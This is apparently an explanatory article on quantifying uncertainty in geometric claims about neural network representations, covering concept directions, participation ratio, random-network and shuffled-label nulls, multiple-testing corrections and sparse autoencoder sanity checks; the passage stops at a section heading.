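# Uncertainty quantification for claims about the geometry of neural network representations

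## What a geometric claim asserts and where its uncertainty comes from

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called its activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, call this vector the input's representation at that layer. A language model's representations of a thousand sentences at a layer with 4,096 units form a table with a thousand rows and 4,096 columns, which can also be pictured as a cloud of a thousand points in a 4,096-dimensional space. A geometric claim is a statement about directions, angles, distances, dimension or shape in such a cloud.

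Interpretability research relies heavily on geometric claims. If a model stores "this statement is false" as a direction, a researcher can use that direction to read the model's state, or push the activations along it to change the output, which is called steering. But every such finding is an estimate from a finite set of inputs, in most cases run through one trained network, and other inputs or another training run might have given a different result. Uncertainty quantification means working out how different the result could have been and attaching an interval, a test or a guarantee to it. This requires first specifying which quantity the claim concerns and what could have varied.

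### What researchers claim

The simplest claim is that a concept is a direction. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, uses a typical method. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, and a second model discarded texts that did not use the concept. Gangloff passed the rest through the network under study, took the activation at each text's last token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the texts about a concept such as "ring", and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The result is the concept vector for "ring". A further claim is that two concept vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, which means the cosine of the angle between them is 0. Researchers tend to take this as a sign that the network handles the two concepts separately.

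Claims about dimension concern how many directions a set of representations really uses. Counting every direction with any variance at all is not much help, because a little noise fills all of them. Many studies therefore use a soft count, the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, write as

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

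where the λs are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes. A cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 36/18 = 2. With equal variance in D directions and none elsewhere, the ratio is exactly D.

When a concept's values come in an order or a cycle, the claim is that they lie on a curve or a loop. Kantamneni and Tegmark, as summarised in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), found the integers on a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in three mid-sized language models. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature generally as a set of values with a distance between them, such as hues around a colour wheel. The claim is then that a continuous one-to-one map takes the values to their representations. If that holds, a span of years must form an unbroken curve that never crosses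 itself, and the days of the year must form a loop. They ranked GPT-2 small's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 by position along the curve, and the Spearman rank correlation with calendar order exceeded 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A curve can put values in the right order without getting the distances between them right. For example, a curve that gave the 1940s twice the length of the 1920s would still rank every year correctly. A stronger claim is that distances along the curve match the concept's own distances up to a change of unit, which makes the correspondence an isometry. Modell and colleagues prove that this stronger claim holds if, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on how far apart the values are and falls as they separate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a different kind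 of approximate isometry in Llama 3.1 8B, between curves through the activations for weekdays or months and curves through the model's output probabilities for the same words.

Another kind of claim is that two networks agree. Networks of different widths have no coordinates in common, so they have to be compared through relations among shared inputs. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), for instance, uses matrices of pairwise relations among the points that belong to a concept. Two common scores are centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures overall similarity between two sets of representations, and mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), which is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both sets.

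### Which changes leave a claim alone

The coordinates of a representation depend partly on chance during training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes of greatest variance, separately to independently trained networks and finds the same clusters in nearly the same arrangement, although the raw coordinates differ. A claim about representations therefore needs to specify which changes count as only describing the same representation differently.

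*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the candidate transformations. Rotations and reflections preserve angles and distances. Uniform scaling preserves angles but multiplies every distance by the same factor. Translation, which adds one fixed vector to every representation, preserves distances but not the angles between representations measured at the origin. A general invertible linear map, which may stretch one axis and shear another, preserves neither angles nor distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common quantities by the widest class of transformations that leaves each one unchanged, and the last column below follows its classification wherever it covers the quantity.

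| Claim | Estimand (the exact quantity at issue) | Usual estimator | Changes that leave the claim unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is a direction | Direction of the difference between the mean representation of all inputs with the concept and that of all comparison inputs | Difference between two sample means | Translation and any invertible linear map, as long as the direction moves with the activations |
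| Two concepts are orthogonal | Cosine between two such differences; the claim is that it equals 0 | Cosine between two sample differences | Translation, rotation, uniform scaling |
| A set has a given dimension | Participation ratio of the covariance over all inputs | Same formula on the sample covariance | Translation, rotation, uniform scaling |
| Values lie on a curve or loop | Shape, up to continuous bending, of the set of representations; for a curve, also the rank correlation between value and position | Nearest-neighbour graph through the sampled points, often with a plot of the leading principal components | For the shape itself, translation and any invertible linear map; for the graph, only translation, rotation and uniform scaling |
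| Distances match the concept's own | Correlation, over pairs of values, between concept distance and distance along the curve | Same correlation, with shortest paths through the graph | Translation, rotation, uniform scaling (not translation, if the study works with cosine similarity) |
| Two networks agree | CKA, mKNN or another score over all inputs | Same score on a finite shared set of inputs | Translation, rotation and uniform scaling of either network separately (not translation, if neighbours come from cosine similarity) |

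The row on orthogonality does not show that angles between vectors can change while a model's outputs stay the same. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on certain internal vectors only through inner products between a vector for the context and a vector for each possible token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that applying any invertible matrix to the token vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors leaves every probability unchanged. But this can change the angles between token vectors. For example, the shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. So a pair of concepts could be at right angles in one network and not in another with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues find a similar freedom in attention, the mechanism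 by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, where the angles between "query" and "key" vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

It is safer to regard an orthogonality claim as a claim about a network together with a stated inner product than to treat every invertible linear map as harmless and give up on angles. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues argued against treating all such maps as harmless, partly because training is not invariant to them. Klabunde and colleagues repeat the practical objection that if a layer has more units than the study has inputs, a similarity score that ignores these maps cannot distinguish between any full-rank representations.

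### From a sample to an interval

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from data.

Suppose a researcher has used earlier sentences to find a direction that seems to separate true statements from false ones, and wants to know whether it also separates new ones. The researcher draws 100 new pairs, each a true statement and a false counterpart, and measures how much further along the direction the true one lies, as a percentage of the typical length of an activation vector. The estimand is the average gap over all the pairs the same source could supply. In the sample, the average gap is 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

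The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically move from one sample of 100 pairs to the next. For an average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 15/10 = 1.5. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1.0 to 7.0. The 95% means that if one computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, on average 95% of them would contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). It is not the probability that the true value lies between 1.0 and 7.0. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviewed 55 studies and found this misreading persistently, even among people with advanced statistical training.

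A p-value is the probability that a sample would give a gap at least this far from zero if the true average gap were zero and every other assumption of the calculation held. Here it is just under 1 in 100. Greenland and colleagues stress the other assumptions because one of them is that nobody chose this analysis for its result. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated directions, none with any true gap, has a 64% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05.

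The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws 100 pairs with replacement from the original 100, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all, recomputes the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these averages approximates the standard error, and their middle 95% gives an interval, again of roughly 1 to 7. For an average, the formula gives the same answer with less work, so the bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as a rank correlation along a curve.

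An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to the estimand as the sample grows. The average gap is consistent, and its standard error falls to 0.75 with 400 pairs and to 0.15 with 10,000. But a consistent estimator can still be badly off at the available sample size. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation under which a set with a true participation ratio of 100 gives an estimate of about 67 from 200 inputs and about 95 from 2,000, assuming all the layer's units are recorded. An error in a constant direction like this is a bias. Standard errors measure only scatter, so a tight interval around 67 would miss the true value.

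### What could have varied

In the example, only the sentence pairs varied, but at least five things can vary in a study of representations: the inputs sampled, the wording of the prompts around them, the training seed, the analysis seed, and the analyst's choices, such as which layer to read or how many principal components to keep.

Input sampling is the best understood source of uncertainty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests its effect on steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat, comparing vectors computed from small subsets of examples with a reference vector computed from 500, across 36 datasets. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeds 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150. These values are slightly inflated because the subsets are drawn from the same 500 examples as the reference. The uncertainty also depends on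 which inputs vary. A theorem in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the variance of a difference of means as a constant divided by N, where N is the number of random comparison examples and the concept examples stay fixed. Increasing N therefore removes only the error that comes from sampling the comparison examples.

Prompt wording is a separate source of uncertainty. To obtain representations of colours, Modell and colleagues put each colour name into the same template, a sentence that gives an object's colour and then asks for it. Adding more colour names would narrow an uncertainty interval for the loop under that template, but would not show whether the loop also appears with different wording.

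The training seed is the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it (the architecture, data, initialisation scheme and objective). They trained the language model BERT 25 times so that others could study the procedure. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which explains why so few people do this. The differences between runs can be large. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the variance of a token's representation across contexts, a noise term that inflates the participation ratio, differs by a factor of seven hundred among training seeds. Gangloff cites Zhong and colleagues' finding that networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learn different algorithms depending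 on the seed.

An analysis seed changes something in the study, such as a data split or the starting point of an optimiser, but not the network. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) learns a set of meaningful directions in each of seven model families, five times per family, with the same initialisation and different seeds. The network did not change between runs, but matched directions had mean cosines between 0.659 and 0.770, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. The subspaces that the directions span agreed better, at 0.809 to 0.890, so a claim about the subspace would be better supported than a claim about any one direction in it.

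Analysis choices also affect results, although they are not random draws and no seed governs them. Earlier plots of weekdays and months in the model Mistral 7B showed circles in the first two principal components. Modell and colleagues added the third component and found a loop that bends through it, with considerable distortion. Gangloff guards against dependence on one layer by reporting results over a plateau that runs from about a quarter of the network's depth to the second-to-last layer. Most studies involve many such choices, and the analyst has often seen the data before making them.

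An interval accounts only for the factors that varied in its computation. Suppose somebody takes the earlier example, where the average gap was 4.0, and trains the same network four more times, estimating the direction afresh in each and using enough sentence pairs to make sampling error negligible. The gaps in the five networks are 4.0, 0.5, 6.2, −1.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.6, their standard deviation is 2.9, and a 95% interval for the average over all training runs goes from about −1 to 6. The original researcher, who had only one network, could not have measured this variation. Using 10,000 pairs would have narrowed the interval to between 3.7 and 4.3, which is accurate for that network but doesn't indicate what gap another training run would produce.

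Errors from independent sources add as squares, so when one network's estimate is used as an estimate for the procedure, its typical error is the square root of 2.9² + 1.5², about 3.3. Using a hundred times as many inputs reduces this error to about 2.9, and adding more barely reduces it further. Sellam and colleagues note that one cannot estimate the seed's contribution from a single trained network.

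Intervals over inputs are still valid for some questions. Gangloff computes 95% bootstrap intervals for relations between pairs of concepts by resampling mathematical structures, which suits the question of whether a pattern in existing models depends on the particular structures in the collection. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, likewise recommends bootstrap intervals for explanations and treats uncertainty about the model as something to address before explaining it. That is reasonable for explaining one deployed model, but not for supporting a claim about what language models in general represent. Yao and colleagues rightly require researchers to show that a geometry is stable across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general than the run they studied. At a minimum, readers need to know which factors of variability an error bar covers, and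 the author checklist reproduced in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) already calls for stating them clearly.

### Four ways for a claim to fail

Sampling error is one of several reasons a geometric claim can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper distinguishes four failures that people often group together as "fragility".

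Estimation error includes variance across seeds, datasets and settings, as well as uncorrected multiple testing. Intervals and tests are meant to account for this error, and they do so to the extent that they resample the right factors and the estimator's bias is small or corrected.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. Suppose the months sit evenly on a circle and a study allows only single directions as explanations. Any one direction then captures exactly half of the variance. With enough inputs, the study could estimate that share to any precision, but the description would still fit poorly. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the residual risk, which is the error that remains under the best permitted explanation. An interval for that error is useful here, but one for the parameters of the ill-fitting model hardly helps.

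Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper's example is a toy system in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for the part of the system that produces the output by switching off everything else. Keeping only A reproduces the output, as does keeping only B or keeping both. Testing more inputs cannot distinguish these three explanations, and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B. But if the researcher forces A to 1, the real system outputs 1 whatever the input, whereas under the explanation "only B" the output would still follow X. Once such interventions count as evidence, "both" is the only explanation left.

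The geometric counterpart is an angle that can change while every output stays the same. Méloux and colleagues point out that better uncertainty estimates do not by themselves resolve this problem. The result to report is the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence. A bootstrap can mislead if the software chooses among these explanations the same way on every resample, because it then gives a narrow interval around one arbitrary member of the set. Ambiguity is harmful when the claim depends on something the evidence does not determine. It is harmless for some claims about a point cloud known only up to rotation, since the cloud still has definite distances and a definite dimension.

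The last failure is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. Its accuracy measures whether the concept can be decoded, not how the output changes when the decoded concept is altered. Gangloff gives a geometric example. A mathematical concept's vector, computed as a difference of means, is nearly orthogonal to the direction that most raises the probability of writing the concept's name (cosines between −0.06 and 0.11 in one 7-billion-parameter model), so even an accurate estimate of one can't substitute for the other.

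A sound measurement can still fail to support a claim, as work on hierarchies shows. Researchers had found that the difference between a category's vector and its parent category's vector is nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector, and they interpreted this as a way for language models to encode hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same construction to word vectors derived purely from how often words occur together, and finds approximate orthogonality there too. Narrowing the interval around the original cosine would not help determine whether a special mechanism for hierarchy exists. Comparisons with systems that lack the mechanism can help answer that question, and Méloux and colleagues expect such comparisons, including those with randomised networks, to catch much of this kind of error.

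## Choosing what a finding must beat: shuffled labels, random networks and raw inputs

Suppose a probe uses one layer of a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and gets 70% of 1,000 unseen reviews right. Guessing would get 50% right on average, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the result is more than 12 standard errors above chance and its p-value is tiny. Suppose the researcher then repeats the analysis on 100 copies of the network with random weights, and 17 of them also reach 70% or more. Compared with these copies, the original result has a p-value of about 0.18. Both p-values are correct, so the result is evidence that the layer carries information about sentiment, but little evidence that training put it there.

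A p-value therefore depends on the null hypothesis (the null), which is the hypothesis that a test can reject. The null distribution is the statistic's distribution when the null is true. Researchers can test a geometric claim against any of several nulls.

| Null | What the researcher does | What a small p-value counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels among the inputs at random and leaves the activations alone | The labels are unrelated to the representations |
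| Fully random weights | Replaces every weight in the network with a random number | The architecture and the inputs are enough to give such a high score |
| Random blocks over trained embeddings | Keeps the trained vector for each token and randomises the layers above | Token vectors passed through untrained layers are enough |
| Random rotation | Rotates the whole cloud of activations at random | The structure has no special relation to individual units |
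| Early checkpoint | Uses a copy of the network saved early in training | The structure was already as strong at that stage |
| Raw inputs | Runs the same analysis on simple features of the inputs, such as word vectors | Those simple features are enough (usually a single score to exceed, not a distribution) |

Shuffling labels takes little compute because the researcher can reuse stored activations thousands of times. But it assumes that, under the null, any label could have gone with any input. If the reviews include several about each film, a probe might succeed by recognising the film, and shuffling labels across all reviews would make that look like a relation to sentiment. Shuffling only among reviews of the same film avoids this. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of whether video-language models encode that they have enough evidence to answer a question, shuffles labels within groups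 in this way. For a claim that two networks agree, the equivalent test is to shuffle which inputs are paired.

Random rotation is the wrong null for most claims in this field. It leaves most geometric quantities and the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe unchanged, so every rotated copy gets the same score as the original and the p-value is 1 however strong the structure is. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual units, such as those in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for readable features in small groups of a transformer's raw dimensions.

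### The Monte Carlo p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns any of these nulls into a test with a standard formula. The researcher applies the same method to B null versions of the system, such as B random networks, and computes

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the observed result itself. If the null is true, the observed result is one more draw from the same source as the B null results, so its chance of being the largest is 1/(B + 1). Without the added ones, a result that beat every null network would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

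With B = 20, a result that beats all 20 null networks has p = 1/21, or 0.048. If even one null network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, so the result must beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With B = 100, a result that beats every null network has p = 1/101, or 0.0099, and a result still passes if up to four null networks match or exceed it (5/101 is 0.0495). The test is valid for any B, but a small B limits how strong the evidence can be.

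*The Signs Were Always There* compares each of three models with one random network, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. The gaps are large: the trained networks score 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68, with chance at 0.5. But readers have to assume that other random networks would have scored about the same.

Comparing a finding with only one random baseline can be badly misleading. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention, in a vision-language model. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one region of an image and measured how much more probable the correct answer became when that region contained the answer than when it was a wrong region. Random sets of heads from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84. No set that researchers would have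 selected as "visual" did significantly better than its random counterparts, but a study with only one random set could have found a large advantage or disadvantage by chance.

### What the dead-salmon experiments found

In the first experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues passed 300 film reviews through a randomly initialized BERT and averaged each review's token representations. Several principal components correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple probe classified held-out reviews better than chance. The title refers to a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon, in which the false result came from testing many points in the brain without correcting for their number.

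The comparison with the salmon is only partly apt, because the random network does receive the reviews, whereas the dead fish had no information about the photographs. The network assigns each token a fixed random vector, so a review's average depends on which words are in it, and "awful" is more common in negative reviews. Some of the correlations may be flukes that come from testing many components. The rest are real, and a larger sample would make them clearer, but they don't show that the network has learned about sentiment.

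Méloux and colleagues then tested a trained network, BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a linear probe for sentiment on 1,000 sentences, with ten-fold cross-validation (each tenth of the data serves once as the test set). They did the same with randomly reinitialised copies of the network. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so these results are only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. They do show that the comparison with guessing greatly overstated the evidence that it had.

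Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better, which shows that the test does not reject every finding. On 500 sentences, probes on the middle layers still beat those on random networks significantly, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Earlier work had also found that part-of-speech accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

The last experiment concerns a well-known claim about "world models". Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear map from a language model's activations predicts where places are. Méloux and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia-160m, a small language model. They averaged its activations over the tokens of each place name and used the result to predict latitude and longitude. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks above them. The score is R², the share of the variation in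 the coordinates that the predictions account for.

The raw embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks gave a slightly higher R² than the random ones. By the final layers, this small difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution, because R² hardly varied among the random networks.

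Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model eventually encodes space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support this, a trained layer must have a higher R² than both the random blocks and the unprocessed embeddings, which reach 0.45. The second comparison is needed because random blocks damage the information they receive, so a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat typical random networks and still do worse than the embeddings.

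*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests the same claim against a harder baseline, static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each name and repeated the original analysis on Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2 models. Most of the language models' considerable advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Within countries, every kind of representation ordered places poorly. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusion between places that share a name, matched the language model Pythia-2.8B.

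Static embeddings are a baseline for what a network adds by processing words in context. They are learned from text, so they cannot help show that a structure needs no learning. The strength of a raw-input baseline also depends on which tokens the researcher reads. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of each name, and 97% of the names span more than one token in Pythia's vocabulary. Before any processing, the last token of such a name represents only a fragment of it, so the raw input looks less informative than it does when one averages over all the tokens.

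Other kinds of input can also carry information about the label. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, a probe that used only the brightness, contrast and motion of the pixels scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5. A video model's score of 0.65 on this task is therefore little evidence of anything beyond pixel statistics. The paper also warns against controls that must score exactly 0.5 by construction. Passing one can confirm that the code works, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

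### Testing many layers and components

Researchers usually test more than one layer. Suppose somebody tests the first 20 principal components at each of 12 layers for a correlation with sentiment, using a threshold of 0.05. If no component is related to sentiment, the 240 tests will produce 240 × 0.05 = 12 false positives on average. Because neighbouring layers have similar representations, these false positives tend to occur in adjacent layers, though their expected number stays the same. The same component may then look significant at four layers in a row, which is easy to mistake for independent confirmation.

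The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k results as findings.

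For example, suppose five of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and the other five give p-values above 0.1. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, so two findings pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so all five pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a survey of many components in which a few errors are tolerable. Its guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a specific technical sense, which is plausible but not certain for neighbouring layers.

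These corrections can make a small number of null networks useless. With 12 layers, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0042. With 100 null networks, the p-value can't go below 0.0099, so no layer can pass, whatever its score. A layer can pass only if there are at least 239 null networks. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict. With 100 null networks, three layers that each beat all of them would pass together, because the threshold for the third rank is 0.0125. With only 20 null networks, all 12 layers would have to beat every one of them for any layer to pass.

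It is often better for the test to include the search over layers. The researcher compares the trained network's best score over its 12 layers with the best score over the 12 layers of each null network. This gives a single p-value that accounts for the choice of layer, and it works with 20 null networks. The test assumes that scores at different layers are on a comparable scale. It supports only the claim that at least one layer carries the structure, unless the researcher compares each layer's score with the null networks' best scores.

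The number of nulls mattered in Kadir and Sonntag's study. Besides steering heads, they tested whether the model needed each set of heads by blocking the set's view of the image and measuring the drop in the probability of the right answer. They tested 12 ways of selecting heads, comparing ten of them with 20 random sets and two with 250. Several of the ten beat all 20 random sets, which gave a p-value of 0.048, while the other two beat all 250, which gave a p-value of 0.004.

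Holm's correction, a stepwise version of Bonferroni's, multiplies the smallest of the 12 p-values by 12. The two results narrowly passed, with corrected p-values of 0.048. They were also the largest effects, at 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random sets, so there is little reason to doubt them. None of the other ten could have passed with 20 random sets each, so their failure is almost no evidence about whether the model depends on those heads.

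### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random networks have caused the most trouble for sparse autoencoders, which look for many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Because there are tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes a description of each one from example texts. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

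Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random versions had interpretability scores similar to those of the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's usual vector in a trained model with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This change removes the consistent vector that a random network still gives each word, so the high scores on random networks probably come from word identity passing through the layers.

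Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features in random networks tended to be active on one token or a few, whereas those in trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A description such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and check, so simple features can score as well as abstract ones. They conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

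How a researcher randomises the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues used the models' starting weights, and also redrew each trained weight matrix at random, keeping its mean and variance. The redrawn networks resembled the trained ones more closely on the standard measures, so starting weights would have been an easier null to beat. The difference may arise because training changes the size of the weights.

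Early replies mostly accepted the result. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that several researchers considered it valid but partly a product of the automated scoring. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later found a score that separates trained networks from random ones. They trained many sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and counted a feature as stable if nearly all the other runs contained a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About half the features from the trained GPT-2 were stable. The share was much smaller for a random GPT-2, although its features' descriptions could still score highly. Whether a finding beats a random network can therefore depend on which statistic is used.

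In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Their restricted autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). They present this as a criticism of the standard evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

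The closest matches mostly came from a version whose directions could move during training as long as their cosine with their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. This restriction is loose, because at the limit 36% of a direction's squared length lies outside its starting direction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary one, and was clearly worse at editing facts. It did about as well as the ordinary one only at predicting concepts. The case against the concept-prediction score is therefore stronger than the case against the other two.

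### Whether a random network is too easy to beat

Showing that a trained network differs from a random one proves very little, because nobody doubts that training changes a network. Méloux and colleagues agree that this is "a very low bar". They add that the same test works with more demanding alternatives, and that a study should state which alternatives its evidence rules out and which remain. For the place coordinates, random blocks over trained embeddings are a better choice than fully random weights because the claim is about what the layers add. A claim that a loop of weekdays appears only once a model can do calendar arithmetic should be tested by comparing the model with a checkpoint saved just before it learned to do this.

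More findings fail to clear the low bar than the objection implies. The sentiment probes failed to clear it at every layer of BERT. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares models pretrained on recordings of brain activity with random networks of the same architecture. On one dataset, the pretrained model scored 0.793 and the random networks 0.691, where 0.5 is chance. On another, the pretrained model scored 0.570 and the random networks 0.667. In a third comparison, which probably separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the pretrained model scored 0.836 and the random network 0.835, though only one random network was tested. Without that random network, 0.836 would have looked like good evidence that pretraining helped.

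Beating a random network should therefore be treated as a minimum requirement rather than as support for any particular geometry. A trained network might beat it because the claimed loop exists, or because training made the representations of the days of the week more similar without arranging them in a loop. Ruling out the second explanation requires a null that keeps the similarity but removes the loop.

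Computing time is a weaker reason to skip the comparison. Méloux and colleagues note that most of these nulls don't require retraining the network under study, and that several need at most one pass of the inputs. The comparison takes longer when the method itself needs training. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each sparse autoencoder, so fitting a new one to each of 20 random networks would take that processor about ten days.

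## Directions, angles and dimensions estimated from a finite sample

Passing a test against a null network is evidence that a structure exists, but the estimate of that structure can be inaccurate. A concept direction can pass such a test and still point 40 degrees away from the true one, because it is estimated from a limited number of inputs in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### The error in a difference of means

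Suppose a researcher averages the activations for n inputs with a concept and n without it, then subtracts one average from the other. The result is the true difference δ plus an error. If each of the d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, then each coordinate of an average has an error variance of σ²/n, and each coordinate of the difference has an error variance of 2σ²/n. The expected squared length of the error is the sum of these variances over all d coordinates, 2dσ²/n.

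Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, the true difference δ between two class means has length 10, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of σ = 1 within each class. With 100 examples per class, the error in each coordinate of the estimated difference is only about 0.14. But the expected squared length of the whole error is 2 × 4,096/100 = 81.9, so the error is about 9 units long, nearly as long as δ. The error points in a random direction, almost at right angles to δ, so by Pythagoras the estimate has a squared length of about 100 + 81.9 = 181.9. Its cosine with δ is therefore about 10/√181.9, or 0.74.

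A second estimate from fresh inputs has its own error, and the two estimates have only δ in common. Their inner product is about 100, so their cosine is about

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2dσ²/n) = 100/181.9 = 0.55.

| Examples per class | Squared length of the error | Cosine with the true direction | Angle from the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 819 | 0.33 | 71° | 0.11 |
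| 100 | 81.9 | 0.74 | 42° | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 0.96 | 16° | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.99 |

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The formula still works if one replaces dσ² with the total variance, the sum of the coordinates' variances. The result then depends on how large the total variance is compared with ‖δ‖², and a researcher can estimate both from the data.

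A direction can classify inputs accurately and still be far from the true direction. In the example, the classes lie 10 standard deviations apart along the true direction and 7.4 apart along an estimate that is 42 degrees off. A classifier using that estimate would misclassify only about 1 new input in 10,000. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified answers to questions as correct or incorrect using only the distance from a language model's activations to the average of each class. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.69 and 100 gave 0.76. (AUC is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.) These results support using class averages for detection when labels are scarce, but a direction estimated from 25 labels could be far from the one that 10,000 labels would give.

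### When one direction looks like two

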